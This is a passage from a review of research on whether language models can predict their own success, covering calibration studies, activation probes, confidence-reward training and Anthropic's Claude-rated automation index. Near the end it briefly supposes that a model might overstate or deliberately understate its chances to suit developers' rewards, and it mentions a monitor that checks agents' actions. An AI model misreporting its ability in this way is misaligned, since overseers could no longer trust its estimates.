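People are often overconfident too, so it isn't obvious that models are unusually bad at predicting their own success. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people and chatbots on the same tasks. In three of its five studies, both groups predicted their total score on a set of items before answering and estimated it afterwards. They saw the correct answers in a short practice round but not in the main one.

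| Task | Participant | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
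| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 30 questions about a university | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

In all three studies, people lowered their estimates after the task, while the chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten cases. Both exceptions involved Claude Haiku 3.5. Gemini's result on the sketches was the most extreme. It named fewer than one in 20 correctly, then estimated that it had named more than 14 in 20.

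In Bittel's account of the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash describes a typical person as predicting 18 correct answers, getting 15 and then estimating 16. On average, people actually corrected their estimates by less than that, and the correction didn't always help. On the trivia questions, people's predictions were about right, but their later estimates were too low. Their average estimate was below the 11 correct answers expected from guessing between two options per question. Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its estimate on the same questions, which made it more accurate.

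People weren't clearly better than the chatbots at telling their right answers from their wrong ones either. On the sketches, people had an AUROC of 0.79, ChatGPT 0.76 and Gemini 0.74. On the trivia questions, people were at chance, with 0.50, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 0.65. People's clearest advantage was in the direction they revised their estimates. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, which chatbots presumably lack.

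In the two other studies, chatbots predicted football results and Oscar winners, and they estimated their own scores rather well. Gemini predicted that it would name 6.13 of nine Oscar winners on average, and it did average 6.13, though over only 15 runs. As with LifeEval, the uncertainty was mostly about the world, and the prompt contained information directly relevant to it.

### Whether stronger models do better

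Studies have not established whether more capable models predict their own success more accurately. Barkan and colleagues found improvement with capability in only one of three model families, and the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested show no clear pattern.

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The newest proprietary models they tested are the three in Kaddour and colleagues' February 2026 experiment. Calibration on exam questions, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4, measures confidence in short answers, so it doesn't show how well a model predicts its success on long tasks.

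*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a more recent comparison, does find a difference between large and small models. It tested GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, and two models with 9 billion each, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B trained further to work in a terminal, where it types commands to do tasks such as configuring systems, repairing code and processing data.

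The models gave five estimates for each task after seeing only its description, and the researchers averaged these estimates. The researchers calculated actual success rates from up to 32 attempts per task, so luck in a single attempt affected the results less than in the other studies. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). The average estimates below are approximate because they come from adding the reported overconfidence to the actual success rates.

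| Benchmark | Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But it would have done slightly better, scoring 0.20, by predicting its actual success rate of 73% for every task. The small models would have done better by predicting a 50% chance of success every time.

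Suvarna and colleagues found a similar gap when models judged finished work. They had each model score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every TBLite task, then picked the attempt with the highest score. Picking at random would succeed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would succeed 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2's succeeded 65%. On one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful, but only one was.

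The estimates tracked task difficulty much better than model ability. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points from the easier benchmark to the harder one, and its average estimate fell by about 22. But on TBLite, the success rates of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B differed by 31 points, while their estimates differed by only about 6. The further training that produced Tmax-9B raised the success rate on TBLite by 13 points, but the average estimate fell slightly.

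GLM-5.2 may be less overconfident mainly because it solves more tasks, and its estimates might be almost as high if it solved fewer. On the Terminal-Bench task token-auth-websocket, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

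## Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

The identical 88% estimates from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B probably came from the task description more than from anything about the models. Estimates based on the task description can still separate successes from failures quite well. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions and 30% of history questions right, and a test has equal numbers of each. Anyone who has seen its past scores can give 90% to every geography question and 30% to every history question. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.81, although they distinguish questions only by topic.

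Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well an outsider can predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B will answer it correctly. They used sBERT, a much smaller model that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content, and trained a classifier on those numbers. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT is too small to know many answers. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets, better than most of the self-estimates in the previous section.

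The sBERT classifier could use clues such as subject and format. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama was mostly right in some subject areas and mostly wrong in others. When Seo and colleagues tested the sBERT classifier on subject areas missing from its training data, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a classifier that used Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the sBERT classifier grew from 6 points to 13. They treat this lead as a measure of Llama's awareness of its own knowledge. But a larger outside model might recognise hard questions much better than sBERT does, without access to Llama.

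### Two models predicting each other

A fairer test compares a model with another capable language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a version from earlier work, in which a model passes if it predicts properties of its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model does. The paper notes that a model could pass by silently working out its answer and then identifying the property from it. That may not be introspection in the usual sense, but it would count as privileged self-knowledge here, because the outside model doesn't have access to that answer.

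If model A predicts its own success better than model B predicts A's, A may just be better at predicting any model's success. The test therefore also has to compare how well both models predict B's success.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answer questions from MMLU, and a third model with access to the answer key marked the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 marked examples to predict either its own success or the other model's, and tested it on about 3,500 other questions. Some of the fine-tuned models saw only the question and the name of the model answering it, while others also saw the answer.

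| Model answering | Model predicting | AUROC without the answer | AUROC with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answer available, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Qwen also scores higher on MMLU, 83.5% to Llama's 78.3%, so it is better able to notice a wrong answer. This ability mattered more than having written the answer. A model may even be at a disadvantage when judging its own work, because the misconception that led to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

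Without the answer, knowing the subject helps less, and the two models did about equally well. Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, with Qwen's predictions about Llama right 78.2% of the time and Llama's own right 77.6% of the time. But always predicting that Llama would succeed would be right about 78% of the time, so AUROC is more informative. The AUROC results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. Qwen was 3.1 points better than Llama at predicting Qwen, while Llama was 0.6 points worse than Qwen at predicting Llama. Averaging these differences cancels out Qwen's general advantage and leaves self-prediction ahead by just over one point, which could easily be noise.

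Fine-tuning might have hidden some self-knowledge, so the researchers also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. It predicted the other four models' success (AUROC 0.82 to 0.84) better than its own (0.79).

Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill, which a model learns from records of which answers were right. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models, including its own, marked right or wrong. It then predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on its own answers, but the first version was trained on eight times as many examples. The result for Phi-3-mini, which was not one of the eight models, is stronger evidence. The general predictor was not trained on any of Phi-3-mini's answers, but it still predicted their correctness better (0.876)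 than a predictor trained specifically on them (0.853).

### When models make the same mistakes

These results don't rule out self-knowledge, because two models that fail on the same questions can predict each other's failures without knowing anything about each other. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If an outside model could perfectly predict its own success on the factual questions, it could use the same predictions for the other model and be right about 80% of the time. Equal scores could therefore mean that neither model has self-knowledge or that both do.

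To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B as each model finished reading a question. Every probe predicted whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. Some probes read the target's own activations and others read another model's. The researchers call the difference in performance the premium gap:

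$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best outside}}$$

On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations did on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success. They may simply contain more information about which questions are hard.

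The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the outside model's success always means the target's failure, and vice versa. The researchers didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe of the outside model could then have learned to reverse that model's signal.

The table shows the range of gaps across the targets on three sets of factual questions, averaged over the models' layers. It comes from a later run that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

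| Questions | Gap on all questions | Gap where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | −0.014 to 0.017 | 0.000 to 0.032 |
| TriviaQA | −0.010 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| HotpotQA | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.025 |

In the main experiment with three models, the gap on disputed factual questions was statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset. There was no such gap on mathematics problems. In the later run, the gap on the competition problems in MATH was slightly negative for all four models.

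Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge about facts but not about mathematics. They suggest that remembering a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which is available to any model. Their results across layers fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was about zero in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew, as it might if the model were gradually retrieving a memory. On mathematics, there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

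The privileged knowledge is weak, though. The researchers also report each gap as a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. Together, the gap and this share imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.57 on disputed factual questions, and at most about 0.6 even with the best layer.

Using only disputed questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about its own model's success now leads it to wrong predictions. A gap on these questions is good evidence that some information about correctness is specific to each model. But it exaggerates how useful that information would be to a developer, who has to predict success on all the questions.

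The result may also depend on the subject. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) had already focused on cases where models disagreed, and found no clear evidence that models could introspect about whether sentences were grammatical. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test programming, so their finding may not apply to the long coding tasks on which agents were so overconfident.

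### Predicting behaviour and predicting correctness

There is better evidence that models know something about how they will behave. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. They gave 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Each model gave a yes/no answer and an explanation. Another model, the predictor, then saw a case that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age, and predicted the first model's answer, once with the explanation and once without.

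The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The models' explanations of their own answers gave gains of 11% to 37%.

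To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families tested, most in the GPT-5 family (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least in the Gemma 3 family (from 35.0% to 33.2%). Most of these models reason before they answer and may have used that reasoning in their explanations. The Gemma models don't reason first, so their advantage, though small, is less ambiguous evidence of self-knowledge.

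Mayne and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that the explanations contain information unavailable from a model's inputs and outputs. The other model was explaining its own answer, not the first model's, and an outsider who had studied many of the first model's decisions might have written a better explanation. The advantage is also small, since the replacement explanations kept about nine-tenths of the gain. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without an explanation, the 4.3-point advantage in the GPT-5 family amounts to about one more correct prediction per hundred.

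For most of the models listed, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction, and for the smallest model 15% did. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

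A model could predict its own behaviour perfectly and still not know how competent it is, because knowing what it will answer doesn't tell it whether the answer is true. Mayne and colleagues counted a prediction as right if it matched the model's diagnosis, whether or not the patient had the disease, so a model could predict every diagnosis without knowing which were wrong. An outsider who knows more medicine could be better at spotting the errors, as Qwen was when it judged Llama's answers. A model can also predict that it will be wrong without predicting its answer. For example, it might recognise that it doesn't know an obscure person's birthday without knowing which wrong date it would give.

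Researchers also disagree about how well models predict their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, that every model is most similar to itself, and that they found no advantage beyond this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models' descriptions of their own behaviour with an outside view, using nine benchmarks. It calls these descriptions "generic" in its title, and found no sign that they improve as models become more capable.

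### Information that stated confidence leaves out

A model's activations, like the token probabilities in the study of medical exam questions, can contain information about its chance of success that its stated confidence leaves out. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of each trivia question, before the model began to answer. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a new question's activations lie along it, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly.

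They compared this score with the model's stated confidence and with an outside predictor, trained on the same trivia results, whose only input was a numerical summary of the question. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models. The Cities questions are about which country a city is in.

| Test questions | Stated confidence | Outside predictor | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
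| Cities | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, every model's activations predicted its success much better than its stated confidence did. The activations had an advantage, because the researchers used marked answers to find the direction and the models received no such help, though 160 examples were enough for good results. Stated confidence was the better predictor in at least one case, Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where it had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the activations.

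The models may use some of this information when deciding whether to answer. Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the prompt asked for a specific answer. Their activations on those questions were even further towards the "wrong" end than on questions they answered incorrectly.

Cencerrado and colleagues found that the outside predictor did better on trivia for five of the six models but transferred less well to new kinds of factual question. They argue that the activations therefore contain a signal of the model's own competence. This doesn't follow, because the outside predictor worked from a summary of the question's meaning, and another large language model might also recognise that a city is obscure. Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' activations predicted success about as well on a normal mix of questions, so much of this signal is probably about the question.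 It could still improve a model's estimates, since they only need to be accurate, wherever the information comes from.

Activations can contain information about a model's success in mathematics, even though the direction derived from trivia questions did poorly on GSM8K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and programming problems, and most had AUROCs above 0.7. They also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. From the activations, probes could predict how difficult the problems were for students (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much more accurately than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

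The model-specific probes were still better than the students' ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, would get wrong. This shows that difficulty for a model differs from difficulty for people, but it doesn't show that the model has information about itself that other models lack.

The information also became harder to extract when the model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still there in a less accessible form. But the flexible probe did even worse than the linear one at predicting the model's success rate over repeated attempts. One likely reason for the decline is that a longer solution depends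 more on steps the model hasn't yet taken when it finishes reading the problem.

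## Whether self-estimates can be corrected and used to measure ability

A developer can use a model's estimates even if another model could have produced them. The estimates can help the developer decide which tasks to give the model or which finished work to accept. Both uses require estimates that discriminate between successes and failures. Estimates might also replace a benchmark as a measure of the model's ability, but this requires the average estimate to follow the actual success rate, so that a better model gives a higher average estimate.

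AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, and overconfidence depends only on their average, so one can improve while the other gets worse. Kaddour and colleagues combined each coding agent's estimates from before and after the work by taking either the higher or the lower one for each task.

| | AUROC, higher estimate | AUROC, lower estimate | Overconfidence, higher estimate | Overconfidence, lower estimate |
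|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.68 | 0.57 | 44 points | 29 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.53 | 78 points | 54 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 46 points | 26 points |

For GPT and Claude, the higher estimate was better for choosing tasks but worse for measuring ability. The differences in AUROC could be due to chance, since each model attempted only 100 tasks.

An AUROC of 0.68 is of limited help in choosing tasks. GPT solved 35% of its tasks. Giving it only the half it rated highest would raise its success rate to about 47%, assuming its estimates for successes and failures formed two bell curves of equal width. Perfect estimates would raise it to 70%.

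Accepting work because its estimate is high is riskier. Across the three models, a developer who accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted 72% of the failing patches after an ordinary review and 45% with the bug-finding prompt.

### Ranking models by their own estimates

If self-estimates are to be used to measure ability, they should at least rank models correctly. Kaddour and colleagues' results allow a simple test of this, using the estimates from the ordinary review after the work.

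| | Actual success rate | Actual rank | Average estimate | Rank by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 1 | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 2 | 61% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 3 | 77% | 1 |

Gemini, the model with the lowest success rate, gave itself the highest estimate. Its estimates were also the highest, followed by GPT's and then Claude's, before the work, at all three checks during it and after the search for bugs, although Gemini led GPT by only one point after that search.

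This example of the failure covers only three models and 100 tasks, too few to show how often it happens. A random order would put the weakest of three models first a third of the time, and the six sets of estimates aren't six independent tests because they came from the same models and tasks. The models' actual order is also uncertain, since Claude led Gemini by only five tasks, which could easily be luck.

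Other experiments had similar reversals. Of the four chatbots that Cash and colleagues tested on trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 predicted the lowest score for itself and achieved the highest. In Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 gave the highest estimates on both benchmarks and solved the most tasks, but Qwen3.5-9B gave higher estimates than Tmax-9B on both and solved fewer. Self-estimates may therefore reveal a large difference in ability but not smaller ones.

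Correcting for models' general overconfidence doesn't fix their ranking. The three coding agents' estimates after the work were about 43 points too high on average. Subtracting 43 points from each would make the numbers more realistic, but Gemini would still come first. Correcting the order requires a different adjustment for each model, which a developer can find only by testing that model.

### What a fitted curve can correct

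Platt scaling, the correction that Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's estimates, makes such an adjustment from tasks with known results. In a common version, the developer converts an estimate p into its log-odds and passes the result through an S-shaped curve:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a s+b)}},\qquad s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p′ is the corrected estimate. The developer chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss of the corrected estimates on the known results. Changing b moves all the estimates up or down, while a determines how far apart they are.

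Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It estimates an 80% chance of success on each of 60 tasks and solves 24 of them. It estimates a 60% chance on each of the other 40 and solves 11. The best fit has a ≈ 0.57 and b ≈ −1.20.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the first 60 tasks | 80% | 40% |
| Estimate for the other 40 tasks | 60% | 27.5% |
| Average estimate | 72% | 35% |
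| Actual success rate | 35% | 35% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The calibration error disappears, but the AUROC stays the same, as it does whenever a is positive.

The average corrected estimate matches the success rate because, at the lowest loss, a small change in b must leave the loss almost unchanged. This happens only when the corrected estimates add up to the number of successes. The method therefore reproduces the success rate the developer measured by marking the tasks. If the original estimates contain no information about which tasks will succeed, the best value of a is close to zero, and every corrected estimate ends up close to that rate.

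Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they tested GPT's curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. If they used the same tasks, an error as low as the 0.01 they report is almost guaranteed. Even on new tasks, an error near zero wouldn't show that GPT can tell its good patches from its bad ones, or that it knew its success rate before the researchers measured it.

Estimates can still reduce the testing needed if they distinguish well between tasks the model will pass and tasks it will fail. A developer can combine results from a small marked sample with estimates for a large unmarked one. Under ideal conditions, this reduces the number of tasks to mark by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. In the example above, r is about 0.13, so the developer would need to mark about 98 tasks instead of 100.

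A correction can also go out of date when the model changes. On the TBLite tasks, Qwen3.5-9B estimated a success rate of about 80% but succeeded 42% of the time, so a developer might subtract 38 points from its estimates. Tmax-9B, which was made by training Qwen3.5-9B further, estimated about 77%. The old correction would lower that to 39%, suggesting that the model had become slightly worse, when its success rate had risen to 55%. The developer would have to test the new model to discover the improvement.

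### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can go further than a fitted curve because it can change which tasks get the higher estimates. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, answer it and then state its confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

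where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with no confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

The part in brackets is the expected Brier score, which is lowest when q = p. An accurate report therefore gives p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

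A cross-entropy penalty would also reward accurate probabilities, but it would break the second incentive. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct. Under the RLCR reward, giving that answer with 60% confidence earns an average of 0.36. With a cross-entropy penalty, it would earn 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, so the model could do better by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The squared penalty can't exceed 1, but the cross-entropy penalty has no upper limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loophole to this lack of a limit.

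Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. For comparison, they trained another copy only to answer correctly, and a separate classifier to predict whether that copy's answers were right.

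| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| **Average of six other datasets** | | | |
| Base model | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
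| The same, with a separate classifier | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. The copy trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the same as if it had always reported 100% confidence. Its error was smaller than the base model's on HotpotQA only because its accuracy had risen; its confidence had not become more informative. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

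On new kinds of question, the model trained with RLCR could still separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong almost as well as before. Its confidence estimates became much less reliable, however, with calibration error rising from 0.03 to 0.21. A developer could therefore use these estimates more safely to choose questions from an unfamiliar dataset than to measure the model's accuracy on it.

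The improvement on HotpotQA also looks smaller by the Brier score. RLCR scored 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for always stating the model's actual accuracy of 62.1%. Some of RLCR's discrimination on HotpotQA may come from detecting that a necessary paragraph was missing, which an outside observer could also do. That can't explain the whole result, since discrimination was nearly as good on the other datasets.

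Damani and colleagues repeated the training with 15,000 mathematics problems, and RLCR reduced the calibration error there from 0.26 to 0.10. They also tried a version that was first trained on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by another model. This version was the best calibrated but became much less accurate outside mathematics, possibly because the extra training made it lose other skills.

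These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and short-answer questions, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents on long programming tasks. Training an agent this way also requires graded results. Kaddour and colleagues think training agents to assess their own work is a natural next step, but they expect the main obstacle to be the lack of reliable results for many kinds of task. A model may overstate its chances if developers reward it for seeming able, or understate them if it has a reason to seem less able, and developers can't detect either from its estimate alone.

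### Training models to predict their own behaviour

A broader approach is to train a model on many kinds of question about itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark from nine types of task. In one, a model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly. In others, it predicts its full answer, how often a given feature will appear in its answers, or whether an edit to the prompt will change its answer. The researchers compare each prediction with the model's behaviour.

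Current models make some simple mistakes on these tasks. In one arithmetic example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that a short misleading addition to the prompt would leave their answer unchanged, but it changed GPT's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini's in all 10. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its program would call a built-in function from a certain list, but only one of its five programs did.

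Raw scores on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a dummy predictor that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour. A skill score of 0 means the model did no better than this predictor. When the question is how likely the model is to be right, the dummy predictor always gives the model's average success rate. Forecaster A in the earlier example, which solved half its tasks and always predicted 50%, would be perfectly calibrated but have a skill score of 0.

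Skill at self-prediction did not consistently rise with general ability. On the questions about edited prompts, some smaller models beat the dummy predictor by more than several stronger models did. Developers therefore can't use this skill as an indirect measure of competence.

To train the skill, the researchers generated examples from about 100 public datasets, leaving out the four used for evaluation. An auxiliary model proposed edits, and the model being trained answered both the original and edited versions. Its answers determined which predictions were correct. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions, with a small bonus for using the required format.

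Training on a mixture of tasks raised the overall skill score for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and also helped Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training on one type of task often helped with others, but unevenly. For example, training only on predictions about long conversations raised skill on the main benchmark for Llama and GPT-OSS but lowered it for Qwen3-8B. Most tasks in the overall score are about what a model will do rather than whether it will be right, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better estimates of success.

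Zeng and colleagues caution against interpreting the gains as introspection. They tested how well fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour and each other's, and found that models were not consistently better at predicting themselves. For example, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although models did predict themselves better in one comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models may have learned general patterns in how language models respond to prompts.

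This matters little to a developer who only needs to know whether an edit will change an answer. It matters more for measuring ability, because a predictor that relies on patterns shared by all models could give the same estimate for a strong model and a weak one. Most of the training labels also described the model before training. The researchers found no significant benefit from updating those labels, but this training changed the models only slightly. Training that greatly improved a model's abilities could make the old labels a poor guide to its new success rate.

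### Claude models as judges of Claude's work

A model's judgement can also help measure something other than its chance of success. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale introduced in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) to track the automation of AI research. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement.

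Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

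Claude models made the ratings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did the work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

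This differs from a self-estimate because the judge rates from records how people and AI divide existing work, and doesn't predict whether an attempt will succeed. A researcher might give Claude a task, reject its first three results and accept the fourth. The judge could reasonably rate this work as led by Claude, even though its first attempt failed. The share of work that Claude leads could also rise because staff delegate more or have better software, even if Claude's success rate on a fixed set of tasks stays the same.

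The large increase since February would be hard to explain if Claude were not useful for the work. But the exact figure depends on where the judge draws the line between collaborating and leading. Using a separate judge prevents the model that investigates a task from also assigning its level, but two Claude models may share misconceptions. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, separate agents running on the same model still overestimated its success by a wide margin. Reading records of past work may be easier than predicting whether a patch will pass hidden tests, so the index isn't necessarily as inaccurate. Comparing the judge's ratings with staff ratings of the same tasks would measure its accuracy more directly.

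*Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Business Today) reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic also reports that a monitoring system checks its agents' actions before they run, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 in August. The system checks the agents' conduct, so it provides no evidence that the automation ratings are right.

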